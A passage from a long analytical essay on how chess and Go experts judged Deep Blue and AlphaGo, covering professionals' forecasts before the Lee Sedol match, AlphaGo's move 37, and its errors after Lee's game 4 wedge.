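In the last game Kasparov made the opposite mistake. His seventh move, a pawn move, allowed White to sacrifice a knight for a powerful attack. He knew the danger, because he had condemned the line in an openings book he wrote with Keene. Schaeffer and Plaat assumed that he had played two moves in the wrong order. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes a different explanation from Kasparov in 2018. He said he had expected Deep Blue to retreat the knight, because machines did not give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. But IBM's team had put the sacrifice into the machine's library of opening moves, and it played the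 move at once. Kasparov's general belief about computers was still reasonable, but it did not apply to a move that people had entered in advance.

A few days after the match, Kasparov told the New York Times that he had to imagine human interference unless IBM could explain what he had faced. In Time he suggested that game 2 might deserve a Nobel Prize. Both times he assumed that the play was far beyond any ordinary program. Friedel's tests cast some doubt on this. He said that Fritz, on a computer a thousand times less powerful, found 80% of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute and most of the rest within six to eight hours. He was more impressed by the remaining 1% or so, which Fritz never found even with hints.

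Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's world title in 2000, went through the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop while preparing for a match of his own. In his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), he recalls being shocked that Fritz played better than Deep Blue. Fritz agreed with Deep Blue nine times out of ten when a move depended on deep calculation, and usually chose slightly better moves when it depended on positional judgement. Kramnik is still convinced that Kasparov was much the stronger player in 1997, while Newborn considers the two essentially equal. On either view, Kasparov, unlike Lee Sedol in 2016, was not judging the moves of a clearly stronger opponent.

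Kasparov's view changed slowly. In 2010 he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an article in The New York Review of Books, that it had only ever been a matter of time before computers became better than people at chess. For twenty years he had said he did not know whether Deep Blue had cheated, but in *Deep Thinking*, his 2017 book with Mig Greengard, he said it had not and withdrew the accusation. While working on the book, he analysed the games again with modern engines. He came away with a lower opinion of Deep Blue's play and of his own, and with more respect for the people who built the machine. He did not forgive IBM, whose conduct he still called a betrayal of fair competition.

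## Why professionals expected Lee Sedol to beat AlphaGo

Go professionals had six weeks to study AlphaGo's games before its match against Lee Sedol, whereas Kasparov formed his opinion of Deep Blue in the middle of a match. On 27 January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 the previous October, and the game records came out the same day. Most professionals who made a public prediction expected Lee to win, and some expected him to win easily, but AlphaGo beat him 4–1.

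### Faults in the October games

Fan played AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the match and described it in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond, 2016), a supplement to the British Go Journal. They played formal games in the mornings, with an hour each on the clock, and fast games in the afternoons, with about 30 seconds a move. AlphaGo won all five formal games. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, Fan won two of the five fast games.

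Manning based his comments on a discussion with Fan and Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional, later added some of her own. They found several faults in AlphaGo's play. In game 2 it chose a long, complicated joseki that professionals had come to think favours the other side, then made a mistake that exposed six of its stones to capture, but Fan missed the chance. In game 3 it gave up a very large corner for too little in return, and later played a move that Manning calls "particularly crass", because AlphaGo's stones could not survive there and Fan gained from answering it. Fan was winning that game until he overreached with a diagonal move.

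Some players also criticised AlphaGo's style. Myungwan Kim, a 9-dan professional, analysed the games for an American audience in late January. SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo "plays just like a human," says top ranked Go player* (2016) quotes him as saying that AlphaGo played gently and rather slowly, with "no fighting". He thought it did not understand the value of sente, the initiative a player keeps by making moves the opponent has to answer. But he admired one bold choice in the last game, which he said many humans would have been afraid to make. Michael Redmond, the only Westerner to reach 9-dan, later told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's openings against Fan had not impressed him. He found them too orthodox and too simple for Black, who needs to play faster or more aggressively to make up for a large komi.

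### What the professionals predicted

The European Go Federation's *In the "aftermath" of AlphaGo* (2016) translates the reactions of several world champions. The table lists these reactions alongside the views of Kim, Hajin Lee and Lee Sedol.

| Player | Strength of the October program | Forecast for March |
|---|---|---|
| Shi Yue, 9-dan | near professional level, much below the top players | probably a difficult opponent for Lee |
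| Chou Chun-hsun, 9-dan | not yet at the level of top players | no chance against Lee, but top level by 2017 |
| Chang Hao, 9-dan | no match for a top player | – |
| Luo Xihe, 9-dan | weak enough for him to beat "with 4 stones" | – |
| Myungwan Kim, 9-dan | like a human professional, possibly stronger than himself | Lee wins unless AlphaGo improves a lot |
| Hajin Lee, professional | stronger than Fan by an unknown amount | 50% for each side |
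| Lee Sedol, 9-dan | slightly weaker than himself | 5–0 or 4–1 to Lee |

Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, recalls in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that professionals gave the program a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game. Even at 10%, if the games were independent, AlphaGo would have had less than a 1% chance of winning at least three of the five. Some computer scientists also expected Lee to win. Jonathan Schaeffer, who co-wrote the eyewitness report on Kasparov's match, said he would put his money on Lee and compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience.

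Luo gave the most explicit argument. He had won most of the more than 100 games he played against Zen, one of the best earlier programs, while giving it nine handicap stones. He had read that AlphaGo won 70% of its games when it gave Zen four stones. Subtracting four from nine leaves a gap of about five stones between Luo and AlphaGo, so he was confident of winning if he gave it four.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the nine-stone figure. Diamond records that Zen beat the 9-dan Takemiya Masaki by twenty points in 2012 with only four stones, and beat another top professional in 2013 with three. The same subtraction from those games puts AlphaGo roughly level with the best humans, or slightly above them. Diamond warns that professionals may not have taken these exhibition games seriously. He also notes that players who understood an early program's weaknesses could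 beat it at much larger handicaps than other players could. After a hundred games, Luo presumably knew Zen's weaknesses very well, but that knowledge would not have helped him against AlphaGo.

Two people became less confident in a human victory after learning more about AlphaGo. In her comments on the game records, Hajin Lee doubted that it was strong enough to play the world's top professionals. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, she put its chances at 50%, saying she had since heard more about the program and was amazed at its strength. On 8 March, the day before the first game, Lee Sedol said that after someone explained the algorithm to him, he realised it might have acquired human intuition to some extent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. He still expected to win, though probably not 5–0.

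### Game 1 in Seoul

Lee played Black on 9 March and began with a very unusual opening. Redmond thinks he hoped to take the program out of its database. DeepMind's programmers told Redmond that AlphaGo had no such database and recognised patterns without needing an exact match. The plan therefore hurt only Lee, who was unfamiliar with the opening. Redmond says Lee got into trouble with move 27, an overplay, which is a move that tries for more than the position allows.

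The commentators could not tell who was winning. *Lee Se-dol, AlphaGo in tight first race* (2016), a news report written during the game, says neither player had a commanding lead after 80 minutes and an American commentator disliked one of AlphaGo's moves. Chouard (2016), an editor at the journal Nature, watched the game with Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind and describes it in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. About three hours in, Hassabis passed his phone to some Google executives, who smiled. DeepMind's technical team could see AlphaGo's estimate of the position, which the public commentators could not. Towards the end, the commentator Redmond said the game was still "very close", while Hassabis frowned and shook his head. Lee resigned soon afterwards, at move 186, with almost half an hour left on his clock.

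Redmond and Hassabis may both have been right, because a narrow lead late in a game can be almost certain to hold. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) calls the game neck-and-neck from start to finish. Silver also said that, judging by the program's statistics, Lee had pushed AlphaGo to its limits. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chouard writes that the commentators were unsure who was ahead, not just by how much. DeepMind's people did not know for certain either. Hassabis said the next day that AlphaGo's estimate was not always correct, although in game 1 it identified the winner before the professionals did.

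AlphaGo's invasion at move 102 clearly surprised Lee, but Redmond had been expecting it because White had to try something of the kind, although making it work required accurate reading. He suggests that Lee may not have looked for the move because Lee was not treating AlphaGo like a top human player. The move was not superhuman, since a commentator had expected it, and Redmond found nothing he would call original in AlphaGo's play that day, which he described as "just plainly strong".

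In January, the professionals had therefore mostly misjudged how well AlphaGo would play in March, rather than the particular moves it made in October. Nothing in game 1 showed that the joseki mistake or the lost corner had been good play.

Lee told reporters that he had never imagined he would lose, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Defeats Lee Sedol in First Game of Historic "Man vs Machine"* (2016). Fan had said almost the same about his own match. Lee felt that an early mistake had burdened him for the rest of the game. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports that after the third game he said he had underestimated the program in the first.

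### Three explanations

One explanation is that the professionals mistook safe play for weak play, since AlphaGo aimed only to win, by whatever margin. Manning had played the program before the match and lost by about 17 points. He was still not convinced that it was of professional strength, because it seemed to make a couple of elementary errors, but he suspected at the time that it might just have been playing conservatively with a lead. Diamond concluded from the five games that AlphaGo played conservatively when it was confident of winning and aggressively when it was definitely behind. Some of the gentleness that Kim noticed may well have been this conservative play.

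Safe play does not explain most of the criticism, however. Caution protects a lead, so it does not explain leaving six stones open to capture or giving away a corner, which lose one. Redmond's complaint was about openings, when neither side is yet ahead. The goal of winning by any margin also cannot by itself have made the October games calm, because AlphaGo had the same goal in Seoul and started a fight early in game 1. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, reports that Redmond repeatedly remarked on how much more aggressively it was playing than in October.

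Another possibility is that five games against Fan could not show how strong AlphaGo was. The 5–0 score certainly could not, because it sets no upper limit on a program's strength. A program that beats Fan with probability p in each game wins five in a row with probability p⁵, which is 33% if p is 80% and 95% if p is 99%. A 5–0 result would be unsurprising in both cases.

The moves contain more information than the score, but Fan's play limited what professionals could learn from them. In *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016), Fan says he became stressed, lost confidence and started making errors. Manning reported large mistakes by Fan in games 2, 3 and 5. An opponent who plays like this sets few problems that only a very strong player could solve. Hajin Lee could tell that AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but not by how much, and she wondered whether it became stronger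 against a stronger opponent. During AlphaGo's first game against Lee Sedol, Redmond was similarly unsure whether it had improved or was adapting its style to him. AlphaGo could not adjust its strength to its opponent, though a better opponent would have forced it into harder positions.

Many professionals favored Lee Sedol because of the mistakes they had found in AlphaGo's play. Those mistakes were probably real evidence of how strong the program was in October, as were the two fast games it lost to a 2-dan, even allowing for the short time limits. The small sample of games was a good reason to be uncertain, as Hajin Lee was, but it does not explain why so many professionals leaned the same way.

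The best-supported explanation is that AlphaGo improved a great deal in the five months between its matches against Fan and Lee. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the program that played Fan as version 13 and the one that played Lee in Seoul as version 18. In February Hassabis told a scientific conference that the Korean press gave AlphaGo a 5% chance of winning the prize, but that DeepMind's internal tests suggested otherwise. *The battle between man and machine* (Prieur, 2016) quotes him as adding that people perhaps did not realise how much the system had improved. Fan said the day before the match that Lee would face a much stronger machine than the one he had played. Hassabis had an obvious interest in saying AlphaGo had improved, and Fan was about to referee the match, but the 9-dan Cho Hanseung reached the same conclusion from game 1.

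Nobody can say exactly how much of the error this explains, because the October program never played a top professional. DeepMind itself had trouble measuring the improvement against human players. Maddison explains that results against other programs may be a poor guide to strength against people, and that the team had only the match with Fan for comparison. Internal tests gave the team some confidence, but it did not know how the new version would do against a player as strong as Lee.

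If most of the error came from AlphaGo's improvement, the professionals may have judged the games they had seen fairly well but wrongly assumed that the program would change little by March. Kim and Shi Yue allowed for some improvement. Chou had watched Go programs get better gradually since 1998, and his forecast of top-level play by 2017 was only about a year too late. In February, Lee Sedol thought the result would be very hard to guess in a year or two, but that AlphaGo had not yet had enough time to improve (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*).

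## The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March 2016. Michael Redmond had found its openings against Fan Hui too orthodox and wanted to see whether they had changed. The next day he told the American Go E-Journal that they had, and that AlphaGo had put pressure on Lee from the start with fast, unconventional moves.

On move 13, AlphaGo left the bottom of the board, where professionals would have extended first, and built a position at the top. Move 15 was a peep, a move that threatens to cut between two enemy stones. Kierulf (2016) notes in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that players usually save this peep for much later and never play it without first extending at the bottom. Move 37 later helped justify these choices, but almost nobody saw the connection when AlphaGo played it.

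### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Lee, playing White, had just placed a stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, to claim territory on that side. AlphaGo played move 37 at P10, diagonally below Lee's stone and on the fifth line from the edge. This kind of move is called a shoulder hit. The computer scientist and chess master Kenneth Regan, who was watching the broadcast, describes the position in a blog post, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016). Redmond suggested that P7 would have been a more normal move, because it supported Black's stones in the lower right and prepared to dispute White's claim to the side.

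After a shoulder hit, the player under attack usually pushes along the edge and gains the points underneath, while the attacker gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Each push secures about two points if the attacked stone is on the third line (one on the first line and one on the second), and about three if it is on the fourth. Players traditionally considered three points a push too much to give away for a wall, so they learned to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line and not on the fifth.

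An extreme case shows how much one line matters. If White's stones fill one line all the way round the board and Black's fill the next line in, White owns everything nearer the edge and Black owns everything nearer the centre.

| White's line | Black's line | White's points | Black's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| third | fourth | 136 | 121 |
| fourth | fifth | 192 | 81 |

Go teachers call the third line the line of territory and the fourth the line of influence, and the two are nearly in balance. One line further in, White has more than twice as many points as Black.

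No real game looks like this, and the calculation leaves out fighting. A wall facing the centre can help attack enemy groups or protect friendly ones, and whether this makes up for the lost territory depends on the rest of the board. Some professionals had already made exceptions to the rule. In a forum thread from the day of the game, *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* (2016), one member pointed out that Takemiya Masaki, known for building huge areas in the centre, had played on the sixth line in ways that gave opponents territory on the fourth. Silver exaggerated when he later said that the move "broke every rule", since it broke only one, which a few top players had sometimes ignored.

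### First reactions

Redmond's fellow commentator was Chris Garlock, an editor of the American Go E-Journal. According to a Wired article reprinted as *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), one of them called the move very strange and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. "Mistake" could have meant either a bad move or an error in placing or relaying it, since Aja Huang was placing AlphaGo's stones by hand and other people were relaying the moves to the commentators. Regan understood Redmond to suspect an error in transmission. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver also recalls that shocked players thought the operator might have slipped. Someone who suspects a slip thinks the program is unlikely to have chosen the move, but has not yet judged whether the move is good.

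Regan at first thought the move looked like a beginner's, because White could answer at Q10 and make the whole right side solid, the result that the traditional rule is meant to prevent.

Staff at DeepMind's London office were following the game with commentary by a colleague, Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo. Marc Lanctot recalls in Dharna and colleagues that Baker was taken aback and paused, then tried to work out why AlphaGo had chosen the move, saying he would not expect to see it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be. Lanctot calls some of this "rationalizing". People who had helped to build AlphaGo were more inclined than Redmond or Regan to assume that it had a plan, so they would have looked for one even if the move had been bad. Lanctot realised how unusual the move was only later, from articles, other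 experts' comments and T-shirts.

Lee was probably out of the room when Huang placed the stone. In a popular story, the move drove him out to wash his face. A poster in the forum thread joked about this, then corrected the post after checking the video, which showed that Lee had left before the move. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to answer, according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37*, or more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes, according to Regan.

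Fan Hui had been advising DeepMind and playing against AlphaGo since his defeat. He also found the move odd at first, but he said that after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. He told Wired that it was "not a human move" and called it beautiful. Fan said this after AlphaGo had won, and he was working with its developers, so his account is not a neutral record of his thinking at the time. It is still plausible, because five months of games had made him more familiar with AlphaGo's style than any other professional, and he could look for the move's purpose while others were wondering whether somebody had misplaced a stone.

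The most dismissive reaction is also the least certain. A member of the forum thread had seen comments about a move that made Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan and long-standing rival of Lee's, and other Chinese professionals laugh. They supposedly said a professional 4-dan or 5-dan would play it. The member asked whether this was the shoulder hit, but nobody in the thread confirmed it. Another member replied, after the result was known, that Gu Li and the others might have to reconsider their criticism.

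### What the 1 in 10,000 figure measured

During the game, Silver had no more insight into the move than other spectators. Afterwards he looked up AlphaGo's calculations in DeepMind's control room and found a probability of one in ten thousand. This was the policy network's estimate of how likely a human was to play at P10 in that position, not of AlphaGo's chance of winning. It appears as the term P in AlphaGo's search formula.

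Google wrote after the match that the move had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Retellings often change this wording. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), for example, says that only one in 10,000 human players would have chosen the move. The figure was an estimate from AlphaGo's network, not the result of a survey of players. The network had almost certainly never encountered this exact position and had generalised from similar ones.

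Silver and colleagues trained the network on recorded games, adjusting its weights to increase log P(a|s), the log probability of the human's move a in position s. The records were of about 160,000 games from an online server, between players ranked 6-dan to 9-dan there. Most of these players were strong amateurs, and more than a third of the games had handicap stones. The network therefore learned what strong players on a server tend to do, and *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* goes a little too far in concluding that AlphaGo knew no professional would play the move. This describes the program that beat Fan, and DeepMind may have trained the network of the later version that Lee faced somewhat differently.

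The one-in-ten-thousand probability that the network gave to a human playing P10 doesn't show that the move was good. The board had about 325 empty points before move 37, so a player choosing one at random would have picked P10 about once in 325 tries, some thirty times as often as the network predicted for a human. The network would have given similar or lower probabilities to many other points, most of them terrible moves. Google reported the same probability for the move with which Lee won game 4 a few days later.

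The figure is more useful for understanding how AlphaGo came to play the move, because a move with a low P gets only a small bonus in the search. If, for example, the network gave a more normal move a probability of 30%, that move's bonus would start out 3,000 times as large as the shoulder hit's. It would shrink to the same size only after the search had visited the more normal move 2,999 times. Redmond, after talking to the programmers, described the shoulder hit as being "on the edge of AlphaGo's search", which fits this arithmetic well. Once the search had tried the shoulder hit, it must have rated the resulting positions highly enough to keep returning to the move, because AlphaGo plays whichever move it has visited most.

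For AlphaGo, the habits of human players therefore counted heavily against the move, while the positions that came after it counted in its favor. Redmond was impressed that the program could "think itself out of" its own pattern-matching. He added that he still did not understand the mechanics, meaning how the program worked rather than what the stone was for.

### What the stone did later in the game

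Lee never got the large, solid territory on the right side that had made move 37 look like a beginner's mistake. He played P11, directly above AlphaGo's stone, instead of pushing along the fourth line at Q10. Regan explains that Lee felt he had to defend the area to the north, because the black stone had influence there and in the centre as well as on the side. Late in the game Black pushed White's border on the right back two lines, and Lee had to defend on the second line, from S10 down to S7.

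Kierulf connects move 37 with AlphaGo's odd opening moves. AlphaGo had played a peep on move 15 without the usual extension and added another stone on move 29. In Kierulf's reading, the shoulder hit made "the whole thing work", and Black even ended up with about ten points of territory there. Fan probably noticed something similar when he saw the link with the earlier black stones. Although the move by itself gave White a generous strip of the side, it also strengthened a group of loosely connected black stones while limiting White.

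Silver says the stone formed a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game. This is a reasonable summary of what spectators saw, but they saw only the continuation in which Lee answered at P11. The critics had in mind a push at Q10, and the game does not show how well the stone would have worked against that reply.

Most experts would never have considered the move, so their error was not simply a failure to read far enough ahead. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) quotes one explanation, that people have a bias towards the sides and corners. AlphaGo has less of this bias and so can make strong moves in the centre that people find hard to grasp. On the day of the game, the forum member who asked about Gu Li similarly suggested that players might still misunderstand the centre. If so, players who followed the traditional rule had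 not read the continuations that would have corrected it. Fan's quick change of mind suggests that the error was not very deep. He could accept this one stone once he had a reason to look at how it worked with the others, without needing a new theory of the centre.

In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries on the match by Fan and two Chinese 9-dans, Zhou Ruiyang and the same Gu Li who had reportedly laughed. According to the American Go E-Journal (2016), they analysed all five games and three that AlphaGo had played against itself, and they could see the assessments the program had made during play. They found its ideas "both exciting and inspiring". Gu Li had evidently come to take AlphaGo's judgement seriously, whatever he first thought of the shoulder hit. But the commentators relied on the program's own numbers, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that it was right.

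### Whether the move won the game

Strictly speaking, no move in Go can turn a lost position into a won one, because the result with best play is already fixed. A player in a losing position can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. If AlphaGo, playing Black, was winning before move 37, the shoulder hit at best preserved the win. If Lee, playing White, was winning, he must have made a mistake later.

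The best move in a position may add little to the chance of winning. People who say that move 37 won the game may mean that any other move would have been clearly worse, which is possible but would not be enough to show that it won the game. Under the S-shaped formula for win probability from the first section, assuming a β of 0.2 for a position where much is still open, a move half a point better than the alternative raises the chance of winning a level game from 50% to about 52.5%. An engine would choose the better move every time, but a player who chose the other would give up only about 2.5 percentage points.

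They may also mean that the move made Lee play worse. Regan, who studies chess players' errors statistically, takes this view. He writes that P10 "did not win the game" in analytical terms, because an expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, but that it was a blow in human terms. He compares Lee with Kasparov, who by his calculations played about 200 rating points below his usual form against Deep Blue. Lee's long think certainly used about a sixth of his remaining time. In the last quarter of the game he had only a minute for each move, and Regan thinks he stumbled for lack of time before losing on move 211. AlphaGo also used up its two hours, but Lee was presumably more likely to panic. Regan has only an impression of Lee's play, not a calculation, so this explanation is no more than plausible.

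Accounts of who was ahead after move 37 do not agree:

- Redmond thought that Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game. AlphaGo then built up an advantage very subtly, after a few slack moves by Lee.
- Lee said after the game that he had not felt ahead at any moment.
- Myungwan Kim, commentating for the American Go Association, was saying around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a ko, a fight over repeated captures, at the top of the board. A member of the forum thread reported this and found it rather frightening if true.
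- AlphaGo itself was confident of winning from about the midpoint, Hassabis said, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. This comes from the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Conn adds that Hassabis's own team had not been very confident.

None of these accounts says that move 37 decided the game. Redmond's, the most specific, places the turning point later. If Kim was right that Lee made no real mistakes, Black must have been winning almost from the beginning, so move 37 did not win the game. But according to DeepMind's commentaries, AlphaGo generally rated White's chances higher, so by its estimates Lee started with a slight advantage and lost it through errors that few people could identify that day.

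One candidate is a fight in the lower left. According to a viewer's comment under *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), a video in which Redmond went over the game again, the first move Lee regretted in the discussion after the game was E5, played there when he could have played F4. The Japanese professional Takao Shinji had thought the resulting sequence clearly favored White and could not see what AlphaGo was trying to achieve. The viewer had agreed, believing that Black had got a heavy, burdensome group and almost nothing else. Four years later, the viewer found Redmond's argument that Black gained by squeezing White from the centre the most convincing explanation so far.

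This misjudgement looks more serious than the one about the shoulder hit. Takao had seen the whole sequence on the board, so he could hardly have failed to read far enough ahead. He disagreed about the value of the resulting position, which playing out the sequence could not settle. The evidence is second-hand, and Redmond's account is one professional's explanation, but it suggests that spectators focused on the move that looked strangest, which was not necessarily the one they understood least.

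One stone also cannot sensibly be assigned a share of the final result, because the parts of a Go board affect one another. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) use this game to illustrate their method in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, which mainly studies how professional play has changed since AlphaGo. They take the position after 75 moves and have KataGo predict who will own each point. Then they repeatedly add a stone at a random empty point and record which groups and contested areas change together. The resulting map has links between groups and unsettled areas across the board, so much of the game was still undecided and connected 38 moves after the shoulder hit.

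### How much of the praise depended on the result

Most of the admiration dates from after AlphaGo had won. Fan's description, Kierulf's post, the second thoughts about Gu Li and Lee's own judgement all came once the result was known. Lee said that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game and, Motherboard reports, that he had not thought its moves unreasonable at any point. Redmond was impressed that AlphaGo had played dangerous-looking moves and "then actually made them work". During the game, the commentators and the London office were puzzled, and only Fan claims to have admired the move at once.

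AlphaGo's win should not have changed anyone's opinion of the move much. Suppose AlphaGo would win 80% of the time if the shoulder hit was good and 70% of the time if it was a mistake. A spectator who considers both equally likely and then sees AlphaGo win should raise the probability that the move was good from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. AlphaGo won four of the five games, so it could easily have won this one despite a poor 37th move.

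The later course of the game is better evidence than the result, because spectators could see what became of the right side and of the stones from moves 15 and 29. But they already knew the result when they traced those effects, and it is easy to admire a stone in a winning position. Kim judged another move from the same game more carefully, before he knew who would win. Two viewers of Redmond's review recall that when AlphaGo played at D14, Kim said during the live commentary that if this was a good move, the program was stronger than he was or understood the entire board.

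The best evidence for the shoulder hit came three and a half years later, when AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) presented an analysis of the game by the engine KataGo. KataGo learned only from games against itself, so it cannot have picked up the move from professionals who admired it, and its assessment of the position does not depend on who won in 2016. However, it shares AlphaGo's basic design, so the two programs could misjudge some of the same positions.

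KataGo chose the same point and differed only on timing. It would have played another exchange, a move and its reply, before the shoulder hit. Professionals were so unlikely to consider the move that it can reasonably be called superhuman, though Fan's account and Takemiya's games suggest that it was not far beyond what people could understand.

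## Real mistakes by Go programs and who recognised them

AlphaGo led Lee Sedol 3–0 going into game 4 on 13 March 2016. Commentators had already seen several moves they disliked turn out well, so they had good reason to doubt their next objection. AlphaGo made real mistakes in game 4, but according to a news report from Seoul, *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016), commentators wondered whether its baffling moves were errors or unusual strategies that would eventually work.

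A made-up example shows why this caution was reasonable. Suppose a commentator objects to 90% of a program's real mistakes and also to 5% of its good moves. The commentator's objections are right about 67% of the time if one move in ten is a mistake, but only about 15% of the time if one move in a hundred is. After AlphaGo had beaten Lee three times, its mistake rate seemed much closer to one in a hundred than to one in ten.

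A commentator who always defers to the program will never recognise its mistakes. Commentators can avoid this by reading out the continuation, which will often expose a real mistake but not a move that only looks odd. Several odd moves close together are also stronger evidence of a mistake than one, since whatever made the program misjudge one move probably still affects the next.

### Lee's move 78

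Lee, playing White, took territory early, let AlphaGo build a large area of influence, and then invaded it. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, Garlock (2016) reports that Redmond compared this plan to the style of Shuwa, a nineteenth-century Japanese professional. Lee had been trying it since game 2 without success, and it seemed to be failing again, because AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game.

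On move 78 Lee placed a stone at L11, directly between two black stones in the centre. This move, called a wedge, threatens to cut the two stones apart, and Black has to prevent the cut without leaving a weakness on the other side.

AlphaGo's policy network gave Lee's wedge a probability of one in ten thousand, the same as the shoulder hit in game 2, so the program had probably spent little time on the move before Lee played it. This explains why AlphaGo did not anticipate the wedge, but not why it replied badly, because it could then search afresh from the new position. Aja Huang of DeepMind said at a Dutch university in June 2016 that the policy network had also failed to guide the search towards the right continuation after the wedge.

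After the game, Redmond called Lee's wedge in game 4 "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win. Someone said at the press conference that Gu Li had called it divine. But a strong amateur wrote in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016) that two professionals commentating for the American Go Association, Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee, already couldn't find a way to make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. Garlock reports that by the next day Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and was convinced the move did not work.

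The disagreement was mainly about AlphaGo's reply at K10. In the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, one member argued that L10, directly below Lee's stone, was stronger and would have left Lee worse off. Another had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie had both found variations that favored Lee. A third checked recordings of the two professionals and found that they discussed the wedge but never examined L10. If that is right, Gu and Ke had not refuted Kim's analysis.

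Analysis by later programs supports the doubters. Huang said that DeepMind had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo now kept Black's advantage after the wedge. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo also keeps a comfortable lead for Black. The two programs could share an error, but Kim, Hajin Lee and Redmond reached the same conclusion by reading the position themselves. The wedge very probably fails against the best reply, though nobody has proved it.

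Lee's wedge may still have been the best move available. A player who is losing against best play should choose the move whose refutation the opponent is least likely to find. Belle's odd-looking rook moves had troubled Walter Browne in a similar way. The wedge deserves praise for giving AlphaGo a very hard problem, but many people praised it as if it had turned a bad position into a good one. Redmond's change of mind is impressive because Lee had won, and the obvious explanation was that a brilliant move had won the game.

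### From move 79 to AlphaGo's resignation

During the game, Demis Hassabis posted that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well but "got confused on move 87". He then clarified that the mistake was move 79, the reply to the wedge, and that AlphaGo had detected it only at move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate fell sharply on move 87.

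For eight moves, AlphaGo rated itself a clear favorite in a position it had already spoiled. During those moves, a professional who had found the right answer to the wedge would have known more about the game than a spectator who could see AlphaGo's win probability.

AlphaGo then played moves that looked simply bad. Yoon (2016), in *Go champion strikes back to score first victory against AI*, mentions several "strange" moves in the middle of the game. Some of them used up AlphaGo's own ko threats, the forcing moves that a player saves for a ko. AlphaGo's search may partly explain this. It averages over the replies it has examined, including wrong ones, so a threat with only one correct answer can look promising even if any professional would find that answer at once.

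These moves were much easier to judge than the reply to the wedge. A professional can see that a threat gains nothing just by reading the obvious answer and noticing that Black has lost an option. The commentators had the skill to do this, but they hesitated because they had recently seen AlphaGo win with moves they could not explain. Kasparov may similarly have looked for a deep idea behind a random rook move by Deep Blue.

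The news report from Seoul cites Hassabis's messages as confirmation that this time AlphaGo really had made mistakes. Spectators who were convinced by these messages were still deferring to the program, because Hassabis was passing on its own estimate of its chance of winning. They reached the right conclusion because that estimate had finally fallen. If it had stayed at 70%, his messages would have reassured people who were right to be worried.

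AlphaGo resigned after move 180. *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that Lee said he had found weaknesses in the program. Hassabis said that evening that his team at DeepMind was not yet sure what had happened. Although team members could inspect AlphaGo's calculations, they asked Redmond, a commentator, for help and went over the key points with him after the game and again at breakfast.

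Hassabis and David Silver explained why the team had not found the weakness earlier in statements that beSUCCESS published after the game. Holes in AlphaGo's knowledge are hard to find from internal tests alone, because in those tests AlphaGo mostly played other versions of itself. An opponent that also rates the wedge as a one-in-ten-thousand move will almost never play it, so AlphaGo could play thousands of such games without anyone learning how it would respond.

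### The dead group in game 5

Lee had just won with White, and he asked to play Black in the last game, on 15 March, to show that he could win with either color. The players were soon fighting over a group of white stones. Google wrote in its summary of the game that an early move by AlphaGo "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". Redmond thought it was a mistake similar to the one in game 4.

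Redmond said AlphaGo's mistake was move 48, where it cut between black stones. Fan Hui, who wrote DeepMind's commentary on the game, puts it at move 58. Fan says in *Challenge Match* that the fight at first went well for AlphaGo. Lee tried to capture all the white stones with move 49, but after AlphaGo's reply he seemed to need a compromise that would lose him at least ten points. By move 57 many live commentators had found a strong continuation for AlphaGo, a connecting move after which Lee could not kill the group.

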